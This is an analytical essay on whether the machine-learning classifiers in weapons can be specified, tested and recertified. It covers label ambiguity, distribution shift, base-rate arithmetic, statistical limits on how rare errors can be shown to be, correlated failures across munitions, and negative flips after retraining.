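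Ambiguous labels limit how strict an error target developers can verify. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to make errors on 1 percent of the examples, so developers cannot use those labels to check a target of one error in 100,000. They can have several people label each example, settle disagreements and add an "unclear" class. This takes time and money, but the disagreements also show where the requirement is vague.

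Rare classes are harder to specify and verify. Suppose two of 10,000 images show a military ambulance. A classifier that labels both as missile launchers and gets everything else right scores 99.98 percent. A separate accuracy target for ambulances would expose the errors, but two images cannot specify what an ambulance looks like in snow, from above or under a camouflage net. Developers can simulate more examples if they know which variations matter.

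Legal categories are harder still, because they can depend on facts that are not in the image. Under Article 41 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A dataset can include raised hands and white flags, but a soldier with raised hands might be signalling to someone else, and a soldier who is surrendering might be lying down or still have a rifle on a strap. The right label can depend on what happened a minute earlier or on a radio message that the camera did not record. Lawyers could label thousands of clips, but their judgments of those clips would not supply a test for the next case. The problem also affects weapons that target vehicles, since the crew of a tank can surrender.

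*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that large AI models could help by drafting requirements from regulations, procedures and accident reports, which would then go through human review and formal checks. That could reveal omissions and conflicts sooner. Someone would still have to decide what counts as surrender in a doubtful case, and the weapon would need the information that decision depends on.

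### Were rules-based weapons ever fully specified?

The assumption that engineers can write down the required behaviour was partly false before anyone used machine learning, and this is the best objection to treating learned components as a special case. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that requirements may not describe everything the software does, which is one reason for measuring code coverage. Patriot's missile-classification rule met its written criteria and still classified a returning Tornado aircraft as a missile. Engineers also could not write a reliable rule for recognising surrender.

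A written rule and a learned component still differ in how much a reviewer can work out from the design. A reviewer can use the battery's written rule to describe every track that it would label a missile, including that of a friendly jet returning fast and low. With a learned image classifier, the reviewer can run any image and see its label, but cannot generally describe in advance the full set of images that would get that label, so someone has to think of the dangerous case or find it by searching.

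How far a component can be specified and verified depends on its inputs as well as on whether it was trained. A large rules-based program can be too complicated for anyone to follow, while it can be possible to prove properties of a small network with physical inputs, as it was for ACAS Xu. If the battery's classifier used only speed, altitude and heading, its developers could try to prove that it never labels a track slower than 100 metres per second as a missile. They could not write an equivalent statement for a seeker that works from raw images, because nobody can define a bus in terms of pixels. Developers who need firm guarantees therefore have a reason to give learned components measured quantities where they can, and to keep the final conditions for firing in written rules.

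## Do test results hold in conditions that were not tested?

Testers of conventional weapons predict performance in untested conditions from a short list of measurable factors and from the physics that links them.

### An envelope with four factors

AFOTEC (2009), the Air Force's operational test centre, told testers in a briefing that battlespace conditions "can be specified in terms of factors and levels". A factor is anything likely to affect performance, such as altitude. Its levels are the values that testers try, such as 5,000 and 25,000 feet.

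DOT&E's *Design of Experiments*, a worked example from the Pentagon's operational test office, applies this method to an infrared-guided weapon that attacks fixed targets on land. It uses four factors:

- Terrain: desert, mountain, urban or coastal
- Target surface: horizontal or vertical
- Contrast between target and background: high or low
- Sun: below or above half its peak height

These levels give 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. An aircraft flies each one three times with the weapon still attached, for a total of 96 runs. Testers measure how far the seeker's aim point strays from the planned one. The design has a better than 95 percent chance of revealing any factor that shifts the aim point by one standard deviation, a measure of the ordinary scatter between runs. The placement of the runs also matters, and DOT&E (2013) pointed out that a calculation based only on their number cannot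 distinguish a good design from a flawed one.

Physics often lets testers fill the gaps between test points. For example, the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance. Suppose a drone returns an echo of 100 units at 10 kilometres. Testers can predict the echo at 15 kilometres:

100 × (10 ÷ 15)^4 ≈ 20 units

The same formula predicts about 6 units at 20 kilometres. If a flight at 20 kilometres confirms that, testers have good reason to trust the prediction for 15 kilometres, where they have not flown. Sometimes they also test outside the envelope to see how much margin remains. A National Academies panel discussed whether to test a system at 25 tons if it only has to deliver 20.

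Test results can fail to hold in untested conditions for rules-based weapons too. Software can change its behaviour abruptly at a threshold, and testers can leave out a factor that matters, such as the long running time that disabled the Patriot battery at Dhahran. But engineers can find a threshold in the code and test on both sides of it.

### Why an image has no short list

An infrared frame of 640 by 512 pixels holds 327,680 brightness values. Testers can describe the scene by its weather, distance and angle, but the classifier's output depends on the pixel values. Two scenes that match on every listed factor can produce very different values.

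*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object they find and label it, on drone images of people in open country. The researchers added simulated smoke to one copy of the images and simulated dust to another. The two copies had almost the same contrast, but one detector found 39 percent of the people in one copy and 6 percent in the other. A test plan that used "low contrast" as one of its conditions would have treated the smoke and dust as the same.

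Small changes can also add up. Take a toy classifier that multiplies each of the 327,680 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and sums the results. If every pixel moves up or down by 1/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.002. If every pixel moves in whichever direction raises the score, the effects accumulate:

327,680 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 1.3

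With two classes, that is enough to raise confidence from 50 to 78 percent, although a person would probably see no difference between the images. Real networks are more complicated, but they also combine many small effects.

DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's developmental test office, states that comprehensive testing of a complex system requires an envelope within which testers can interpolate, and that machine learning has no underlying theory to supply one. The page also warns of "chaotic changes" after small variations in input. This overstates the effect of random variations, which usually don't change the label, but testers cannot assume that every small variation is harmless.

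### The Air Force's 25 percent

The best-known military example is a test of an experimental target-recognition program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

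The 90 percent was the program's own confidence, which stayed high while its accuracy fell sharply. A weapon that acted on any label above 85 percent confidence could therefore have acted on many wrong labels. Simpson blamed the training data.

The public account does not name the program, give the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so outsiders cannot tell which change caused the problem. The case does show that a test with new data can expose the problem before anyone fields the system.

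### Newer tests of radar, infrared and camouflage

Later researchers have published their designs and numbers. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 194,324 radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. They trained ten classifiers on a mixture of all the conditions, then again with some conditions reserved for testing. The table gives the results for SARATR-X, a model already trained on other radar images.

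Two studies come from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle detector trained on three sets of infrared drone images and tested on two new sets. One new set resembled the training images, and the other was recorded by drones flying at only 5 to 20 metres. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to distinguish 15 types of military vehicle, using 360 pictures without camouflage, and then tested on photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering.

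Both TNO studies report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds objects, labels them correctly and draws tight boxes around them, so the score is not the percentage of objects found.

| Study | Change between training and test | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 96.4% correct | 19.5% correct |
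| Liu and colleagues | Radar looks down at 60 degrees instead of 15 | 96.4% correct | 20.5% correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Different radar frequency band | 96.4% correct | 89.2% correct |
| Liu and colleagues | Different orientation of the radar waves | 96.4% correct | 84.6% correct |
| Eker and colleagues | New dataset, similar view | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP |
| Eker and colleagues | New dataset, much lower flight | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP |
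| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP |

How far accuracy drops depends heavily on what changes. A new radar band did little harm, but a steeper angle greatly reduced accuracy. SARATR-X scored 39.9 percent across all the new angles and 84.6 percent across the new wave orientations. Both experiments used the same number of training images, so smaller training sets do not explain the difference. In woodland it scored 2.7 percent, close to the 2.5 percent expected from guessing among 40 types.

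Scores in familiar conditions also poorly predicted which model would do best elsewhere. HDANet, a model that also learns to separate the vehicle from its background, scored only 89.1 percent in familiar conditions but led in the new scenes with 33.6 percent. *SULAND v2* (2026) reports that the ranking of landmine detectors changed in a similar way when they moved to unfamiliar sites. A program that chooses its model by test-range scores may therefore miss the one that would perform best in new conditions.

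Part of the drop in the infrared study comes from harder images. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the low-flying dataset to the training data, the detector's score on that dataset more than doubled, to 52.3 mAP, but was still below its score in familiar conditions.

The camouflage test used only 303 web images and one type of detector. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A weapon would need to make the same distinction to spare friendly tanks.

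Darkness had the largest effect. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that in heavy simulated rain, the three detectors missed at most 11 percent of the people they had found in clear images from one of the two datasets. In a simulated dim dusk, the detectors missed everyone they had found in clear images from either dataset. In 300 real night images, they found 2 of 759 people. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who are at a high school, ran the whole study on one consumer graphics card, so a basic audit of this kind need not be expensive.

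### When real targets are rare

Test results can also mislead when every image looks familiar, because the mix of targets has changed. Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1 percent of friendly ones. The share of its alarms that are right is:

(hostile tracks × 0.99) ÷ (hostile tracks × 0.99 + friendly tracks × 0.01)

If a test contains 1,000 tracks of each kind, the classifier raises 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99 percent are right. Now suppose there are 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, roughly the ratio of friendly flights to ballistic missiles over Iraq in 2003:

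0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 40) ≈ 2.4 percent

The classifier still recognises both kinds of track as well as before, but about 40 of every 41 alarms now concern friendly aircraft. To make 99 percent of alarms correct at this ratio, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 400,000. Confirming the lower rate would take a great many trials.

Confidence scores can mislead in the same way. A confidence of 98 percent corresponds to odds of 49 to 1. If developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks, and its confidences were accurate for that mix, the odds in the battle would be 49 to 4,000, a probability of about 1.2 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the ratio of hostile to friendly tracks in advance, but it can change within minutes when a raid begins.

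The same arithmetic applies to a rules-based classifier. Testers should therefore report the two error rates separately for both kinds of classifier, and commanders should calculate what share of alarms would be correct in the traffic they expect.

### Opponents who search for gaps

Testers can include countermeasures they know about. DOT&E's example plan adds 30 runs with GPS jamming and infrared countermeasures, and it also provides for camouflage. In its trials against moving ships, one factor is whether defences against the seeker are present. These tests treat an enemy's measures as a fixed condition, like terrain.

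An adaptive opponent watches what works and tries again. Suppose a classifier gives the right label in 95 of 100 equally common conditions. When the weather determines the condition, the classifier is right 95 percent of the time. But it can be wrong every time if an opponent discovers one of the other five conditions and can reproduce it, a risk that the average result of a trial does not measure.

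Opponents also exploit written rules. For example, an aircraft could evade the battery's hypothetical missile rule by staying below 250 metres per second. Engineers can see that gap by reading the rule, but they have to search for the gaps in a learned classifier. However, an opponent may not have the weapon's software, and it can rarely control exactly what a moving sensor detects.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter training images to cause errors and then train the model to label them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models trained this way. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they correctly labelled an average of 73.1 percent of ordinary images, but 46.7 percent when an automated attack could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered images, on which the same designs scored about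 8.5 points higher with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the most robust model scored 93.6 percent on ordinary images and 75.3 percent under an attack of up to 8/255.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks assume control of every pixel in a digital image. A real opponent usually controls less of the image but can change that part by much more. The percentages therefore do not predict how often a weapon would fail, but they show that developers have not solved even a narrow, precisely defined version of the problem. Resistance to attack also does not guarantee resistance to weather. *ARMOR* (2026) tests aerial detectors hardened against attack and finds that simulated weather lowered every model's confidence scores.

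The Department of Defense's 2024 manual for testers lists performance under adversarial attack among the things that testers may evaluate, and it says that the independent test set should grow over time. Testers can add a countermeasure to the set only after somebody has seen it, so the set cannot include those that an enemy is keeping secret for a war.

### Can a classifier recognise unfamiliar inputs?

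A weapon could tolerate gaps in its envelope if it held fire whenever it met one. The simplest way to detect a gap is to reject any label with low confidence. This fails when confidence stays high, as in the Air Force test. More elaborate checks compare the network's internal values for an input with those for the training examples, and reject the input if they differ too much.

*Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey, describes two kinds of unfamiliar input that researchers use to test these checks. "Far" inputs, such as pictures of textures shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, differ greatly from the training data. "Near" inputs belong to new classes that resemble the known ones. For a classifier of military vehicles in radar images, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses inputs ranging from random noise to radar images taken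 from a higher angle. Near inputs matter more for weapons because a seeker is unlikely to encounter random noise but may well encounter an ambulance that resembles a missile launcher.

Engineers commonly measure such a check by setting it to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs and counting how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. Even if it accepted none, it would reject 5 percent of the familiar inputs. With 4,000 friendly tracks for each hostile one, that means 200 needless warnings per hostile track. Engineers can loosen the check to reduce the warnings, but it will then accept more unfamiliar inputs.

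A detector can also be useless because it reports too few objects. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested general-purpose detectors on images from aircraft and satellites. In one setting, 93 percent of a detector's reports were correct, but it found only 2.3 percent of the objects.

According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), an object detector can mistakenly give an unknown object a known label or ignore it. The second error is harder to catch because there is no label to check. When the detectors in *AegisBench* failed in the dark, they returned frames without boxes, which looked the same as frames of empty ground.

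A light meter could have warned the operators in that case, because darkness is easy to measure. A contrast meter could not have distinguished the smoke from the dust. Engineers can therefore build reliable warnings into a weapon for the limits of its envelope that they know and can measure.

### Do broader data and larger models close the gap?

Many developers would reply that these failures come from narrow training. If a model learns from enough places, sensors and seasons, few conditions will be new to it. Foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets before adapting them to a task, take this idea furthest.

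The radar results partly support the reply. SARATR-X has the same design as HiViT, another model in the comparison, but had extra training on radar images. That training raised accuracy from 70.7 to 89.2 percent on a new radar band, but only from 15.8 to 19.5 percent in new scenes.

Artificial training images also help. Stein and colleagues used an AI image editor to add camouflage to their training pictures, which raised the score on real camouflage from 56.8 to 69.9 mAP without lowering it on uncovered vehicles. But the score on multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, apparently because the editor could not reproduce its appearance. After they adapted the editor with 14 real examples, the score rose to 76.5.

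Eker and colleagues converted colour images from the low-flying dataset into artificial infrared ones. The best mixture of converted and greyscale images raised the score from 25.6 to 41.6 mAP, compared with 52.3 for real infrared images. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on mild simulated darkness, which helped in deeper simulated darkness but not in real night images. In all three studies, the researchers knew which condition they were preparing for and extended the envelope to cover it, so the results give no assurance about conditions that nobody has thought of.

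Tsourveloudis tested the reply more directly by running five general detectors on aerial images without retraining them. The best, OWLv2, had learned from 10 billion pairs of images and text. It found about 25 percent of the objects, and 69 percent of its detections were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines those two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, was 0.53 on one aerial dataset and 0.12 on another. Some of the errors came from overlapping labels, since the 80 categories included both "vehicle" and "small car". Another detector scored about 15 times higher when it was given only the categories present in each image, but its score was still poor.

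None of these studies tested the strongest general models of late 2026, which may do better. But using a larger model or more training data does not reliably solve the problem. In *SULAND v2*, larger versions of a detector did not consistently keep more of their accuracy at new sites. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and found that resistance to attack improved less and less as the datasets grew. A munition must also run its model on a small onboard computer, which may rule out the largest models.

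Broad data will probably help most with a weapon that stays in one place. The developers of the airbase battery could record the sky above the base through a full year of weather and traffic, then train and test the classifier on those recordings. But the developers of a munition meant for use anywhere in the world cannot know which landscapes to record.

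## How many tests would show that unintended engagements are rare?

Suppose the airbase battery's classifier makes no dangerous mistake in a long series of trials, all under conditions it will meet in use. Testers can then calculate an upper limit on its error rate, but they can't conclude that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the classifier labels a friendly aircraft as a missile in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the value of *p* that would leave only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

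(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, testers can say with 95 percent confidence after 300 trials without an error that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without an error, or about 47,000 if one trial goes wrong. Even that rate may not be reassuring. If 100 friendly aircraft pass the base every day, the system would mislabel one as a missile about every 100 days.

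Missile programs cannot fire 30,000 missiles. THAAD, a US system that intercepts ballistic missiles, hit its target in all 16 intercept attempts between 2006 and 2019. Sixteen successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 17 percent. The firings also showed little about unintended engagements, because a trial can reveal one only if something is present that the weapon could wrongly attack.

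### How older programs filled the gap

Engineers made up for the shortage of firings by testing parts. In this method, engineers model how each part affects the whole product, then feed in reliability data from cheaper tests or from earlier products that used the same parts (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993).

For example, suppose a missile can arm itself by accident only if two switches both fail. If each fails once in 1,000 uses, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing is:

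1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Supporting the figure for each switch takes about 3,000 bench tests with no failures, or 6,000 in total. Testing complete missiles to the same standard would take 3 million trials.

Engineers used physics to help justify the assumptions. Two switches with separate housings and power supplies are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and a part that survives twice its normal load should survive the normal one. Engineers also built flight simulations from the equations of motion, checked them against a few live firings, and then simulated thousands of launches, more than any program could have paid for in live tests.

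These methods work well for parts that wear out or break but can miss design mistakes, because engineers usually derive the model from the design. Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses supporting claims of very rare accidents are "so often wrong".

### Why software resists the same treatment

Software fails when an input triggers a fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

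Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program's failure record in an earlier experiment and calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also calculated that after a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, testers with no other evidence should give it only even odds of lasting another 1,000.

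Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team to handle correctly.

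Testing cannot easily rule out such joint failures. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A team that then assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

These arguments concern extremely low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their conclusion in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them. How much testing can prove depends on the system and the available evidence. Testing can feasibly demonstrate a rate of 1 in 10,000 if trials are easy to run. This seems to favour learned classifiers, because a computer can label 30,000 stored images quickly, but these may not amount to 30,000 independent trials.

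### 3,000 images from 30 flights

Suppose an aircraft makes 30 flights over military and civilian vehicles and takes 100 images on each. The classifier labels all 3,000 correctly, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent. But the images from one flight share the same light, season and background, and often show the same vehicle. If the classifier gets one of them wrong, it will probably get others from that flight wrong too. Statisticians correct for this with a formula:

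effective number of images = *N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the total number of images, *m* is the number per flight, and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same flight. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the classifier gets each flight entirely right or entirely wrong. With a correlation of 0.3:

3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3,000 ÷ 30.7 ≈ 98

The upper limit rises from 0.1 percent to 3 ÷ 98, or about 3.1 percent. To lower it much, testers need more flights, because taking more images on the same flights would hardly help. At this correlation, 30 flights can never count for more than 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 independent images, even if the camera takes a million.

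| Error rate to rule out | Independent clean trials needed | Clean flights needed, with 100 images each and a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About 92 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About 920 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | About 9,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | About 920,000 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Testers cannot measure the real correlation from tests that produced no errors, but they could estimate it from the mistakes of an earlier version of the classifier. The cautious alternative is to count each flight as one trial, which raises the upper limit for 30 flights to about 10 percent.

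Tests of rules-based software need the same correction. A rule that misclassifies a descending jet as a missile on one radar sweep will probably do so on the next. But engineers can read the rule, see that it depends on speed, altitude and heading, and vary those three. For an image classifier, they often do not know which features shared by images from the same flight affect the result, so they have to vary all of them by flying at other times and places.

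### One mistake, ten munitions

Copies of a learned component also share their errors. Suppose a commander launches ten munitions at a group of missile launchers with a bus parked nearby, and each munition has a 1 percent chance of attacking the bus. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten would attack it would be 1 in 100 billion billion. But if all ten carry the same trained weights and receive the same sensor input, either all of them will attack the bus or none will, and the chance that all ten attack it is 1 in 100.

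The average number of wrong attacks per salvo is 0.1 in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would not distinguish them. A real salvo will fall between the two, because the munitions approach from different angles. Engineers who multiply the probabilities, as they would for two independent switches, could still badly underestimate the risk of a mass error.

Copies of rules-based software share faults too. Every Patriot battery running the same software as the one at Dhahran had the same clock error. Developers could train a different network for each munition, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the networks would still tend to fail on the same difficult scenes, especially if they were trained on the same images.

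### Can simulated images make up the numbers?

A simulator can show a bus from any angle and in any weather, and the Department of Defense directive calls for modelling and simulation "whenever feasible" when programs retest changed software. A million independent simulated scenes without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3 in a million, but only for scenes like those the simulator produces. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very large simulated tests practical. The main doubts are then whether the simulated test is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly.

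Suppose 1 in 1,000 real scenes contains something the simulator cannot reproduce, as Patriot's training simulator could not reproduce the false tracks over Kuwait. The million simulated scenes would provide no evidence about such scenes. If the classifier fails on every real scene of this kind, its error rate in the field will be at least 1 in 1,000. To show that such scenes are rarer than 1 in 10,000, testers would have to check about 30,000 independent real scenes, the number they hoped to avoid collecting.

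In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone-image experiments, simulated dusk correctly showed that their detectors fail in the dark. But a simulated test of the detectors they retrained on artificial darkness would have given false reassurance, because the improvement did not carry over to real night images. The experiments support using simulation to find failures. They did not test whether a very low error rate in simulation stays low in the field, which an official approving a weapon would need to know.

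### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best evidence that a system with learned components can build up a convincing statistical record. In 2016 RAND, a US research organisation, asked whether developers could show that such cars are safe by test-driving them. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND's researchers calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to match that rate with 95 percent confidence. The rule of three gives the same answer:

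3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

Ten years later, driving on that scale is possible. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was about 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026). Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

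An independent analysis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar reduction over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After the researchers removed minor incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police, Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths. Its analysis leaves out freeways, and it combines successive software versions because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post by a researcher who helped reanalyse RAND's problem, says it is normally wrong to assume that nothing changes while the miles accumulate. It also argues that mileage should add to the evidence developers already have, since nobody would build such a car without taking precautions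 first.

Waymo collected most of this evidence after it had started carrying the public. It approves each software release before deploying it, based on a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence), and later uses the crash data to check the approval process. An official certifying a weapon needs the evidence before the weapon is fielded.

Weapons also rarely get comparable use. Self-driving taxis operate every day, their safety can be compared with police records of human drivers, and the cars usually finish a trip with their data intact. A munition attacks once and destroys its own sensors. The side that fired it may never learn who was in the vehicle it hit, and a peacetime army may use no munitions for years.

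Air-defence batteries could gather trials more easily. The airbase battery could run its classifier with the launchers switched off and compare the labels with the known identities of passing aircraft. At 100 friendly flights a day, it would record 30,000 flights in 300 days, and ten such bases could record the same number in a month. But many of those flights would involve the same aircraft on the same approach, so they would amount to fewer than 30,000 independent trials. Few would resemble wartime traffic, and hardly any of the tracks would be hostile. Patriot operated in much more realistic conditions over Iraq in 2003, but its mistaken engagements there killed three people.

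### Is there an official limit?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a maximum acceptable rate of unintended engagements. The directive provides for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but does not specify any. The closest public figures are the probability levels in MIL-STD-882E, which apply to mishaps of every kind. Officials may have set classified limits for particular weapons.

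Civil aviation's published requirement for critical airliner systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, which Littlewood and Strigini equate to about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But that requirement excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini also point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protecting troops from the enemy takes sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs that prevent accidents. A battery that holds fire whenever a target's identity is uncertain will shoot down fewer friendly aircraft but let more missiles through.

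A weapon's testers need a numerical target for design faults before they can work out whether to plan for 300 trials without a failure or 3 million. Some engineers oppose any such target because they worry that it wastes resources and encourages self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini describe this concern, but reply that nobody can judge which engineering practices give better assurance without estimating how often the resulting systems will fail.

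## Does an approval survive retraining?

Officials approve a weapon based on tests of one version. Its developers will later change the software, so certification assumes they can isolate each change and retest whatever it could have affected. DoD Directive 3000.09 describes that software as a set of operating states, with a matrix of the possible transitions between them.

### What the state transition matrix records

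Suppose the airbase battery has three states. In standby its launchers are locked, in tracking it follows and labels objects, and in engaging it fires at one of them. Its matrix would look like this:

| From | To standby | To tracking | To engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | – | Yes | No |
| Tracking | Yes | – | Yes |
| Engaging | Yes | Yes | – |

Suppose a programmer shortens the start-up routine and accidentally lets the battery go straight from standby to engaging. A regression test that tries every move will find that the software now allows one the matrix ruled out. Such a change may require new operational tests of the whole weapon under both the 2012 and 2023 texts of the Department of Defense directive.

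If developers retrain the classifier instead, every cell in the matrix stays the same, because the matrix records whether a move is possible but not which aircraft can cause it. A friendly jet that didn't trigger the move from tracking to engaging under the old version may now trigger it.

A change to a written rule can also leave every cell of the matrix the same. For example, an engineer might lower the speed threshold in the battery's missile rule from 250 to 200 metres per second. But the engineer can work out that the only tracks to change label will be those between the two speeds that are flying low and towards the base, and can retest those.

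Retraining has wider effects because every label depends on the same weights. Take a toy classifier that labels a track a missile if its score is above zero, with speed and altitude on an invented scale:

missile score = speed − *w* × altitude

Suppose an air-defense battery's classifier scores each object as speed − *w* × altitude and labels it a missile if the score is positive. With *w* at 1, a friendly drone at speed 3 and altitude 2 scores 1, so the classifier wrongly labels it a missile. Retraining raises *w* to 2, which corrects the error by lowering the drone's score to −1. But a real missile at speed 5 and altitude 3 now also scores −1, down from 2, so the battery does not fire at it. An engineer can calculate every label that changes when the classifier has only one weight, but with millions of weights, engineers generally have to run examples through both versions and compare the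 results.

### A better classifier with 200 new errors

Suppose a new version of the battery's classifier raises accuracy from 95 to 96 percent on 10,000 test cases. It fixes 3 percent of the cases and breaks 2 percent:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 9,300 | 200 |
| **Old version wrong** | 300 | 200 |

The new version makes 400 errors where the old one made 500, but 200 of the 400 are on cases that the old version got right. Researchers call these new errors negative flips. An update that fixed 100 errors and broke nothing would show the same one-point gain. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) compares two updates with the same overall effect, one of which breaks one case in ten and the other three in ten.

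The danger also depends on which new errors the retrained classifier makes. If the 200 new errors are hostile drones labelled as missiles, the battery will fire at them either way. But if they are friendly jets labelled as missiles, the more accurate version is probably more dangerous. A regression test for a retrained classifier therefore has to compare the versions case by case and count each kind of mistake separately.

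### How many reversals can developers prevent?

The 2 percent in the example is modest compared with published experiments. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained one network on half of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained a larger network on all of them. On the original categories, the error rate fell from 25.6 to 22.3 percent. But the new network got 6.1 percent of the images wrong that the old one had got right, so it must have corrected the old network's errors on about 9.4 percent.

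The paper's own method cut the reversals to 3.5 percent and the error rate to 19.8 percent. The first part of the method adds a bonus to the new categories' scores during training, so the network has to learn to recognise the old categories by a wider margin. Developers remove the bonus before use. The second part trains the network to imitate two others, the old network and a new one trained in the ordinary way, with extra emphasis on the images that each labels correctly.

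These networks started from random weights, which tends to produce the most reversals. But when Ricci and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network on another set of photographs, ordinary training still broke 7.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.3 percent for their method. Averaging the outputs of several networks also helps, but running them all takes computing power that a small munition may lack.

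When developers update a model, they can also suppress new errors in the class that matters most. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto et al., 2025) describes a Fujitsu project that did this for one chosen class in a classifier of car images. The battery's developers might choose friendly aircraft, but they would still have to check for new errors elsewhere, such as missiles that the new version mistakes for jets.

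Testers could save time if they knew which cases an update was likely to break. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict such failures in language models. Low confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures that compared the old and new versions more often helped with harder mathematics and code. No single signal was best for every update. If radar-track classifiers behave similarly, testers cannot safely skip the cases that look easy.

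### Keeping a change within its limits
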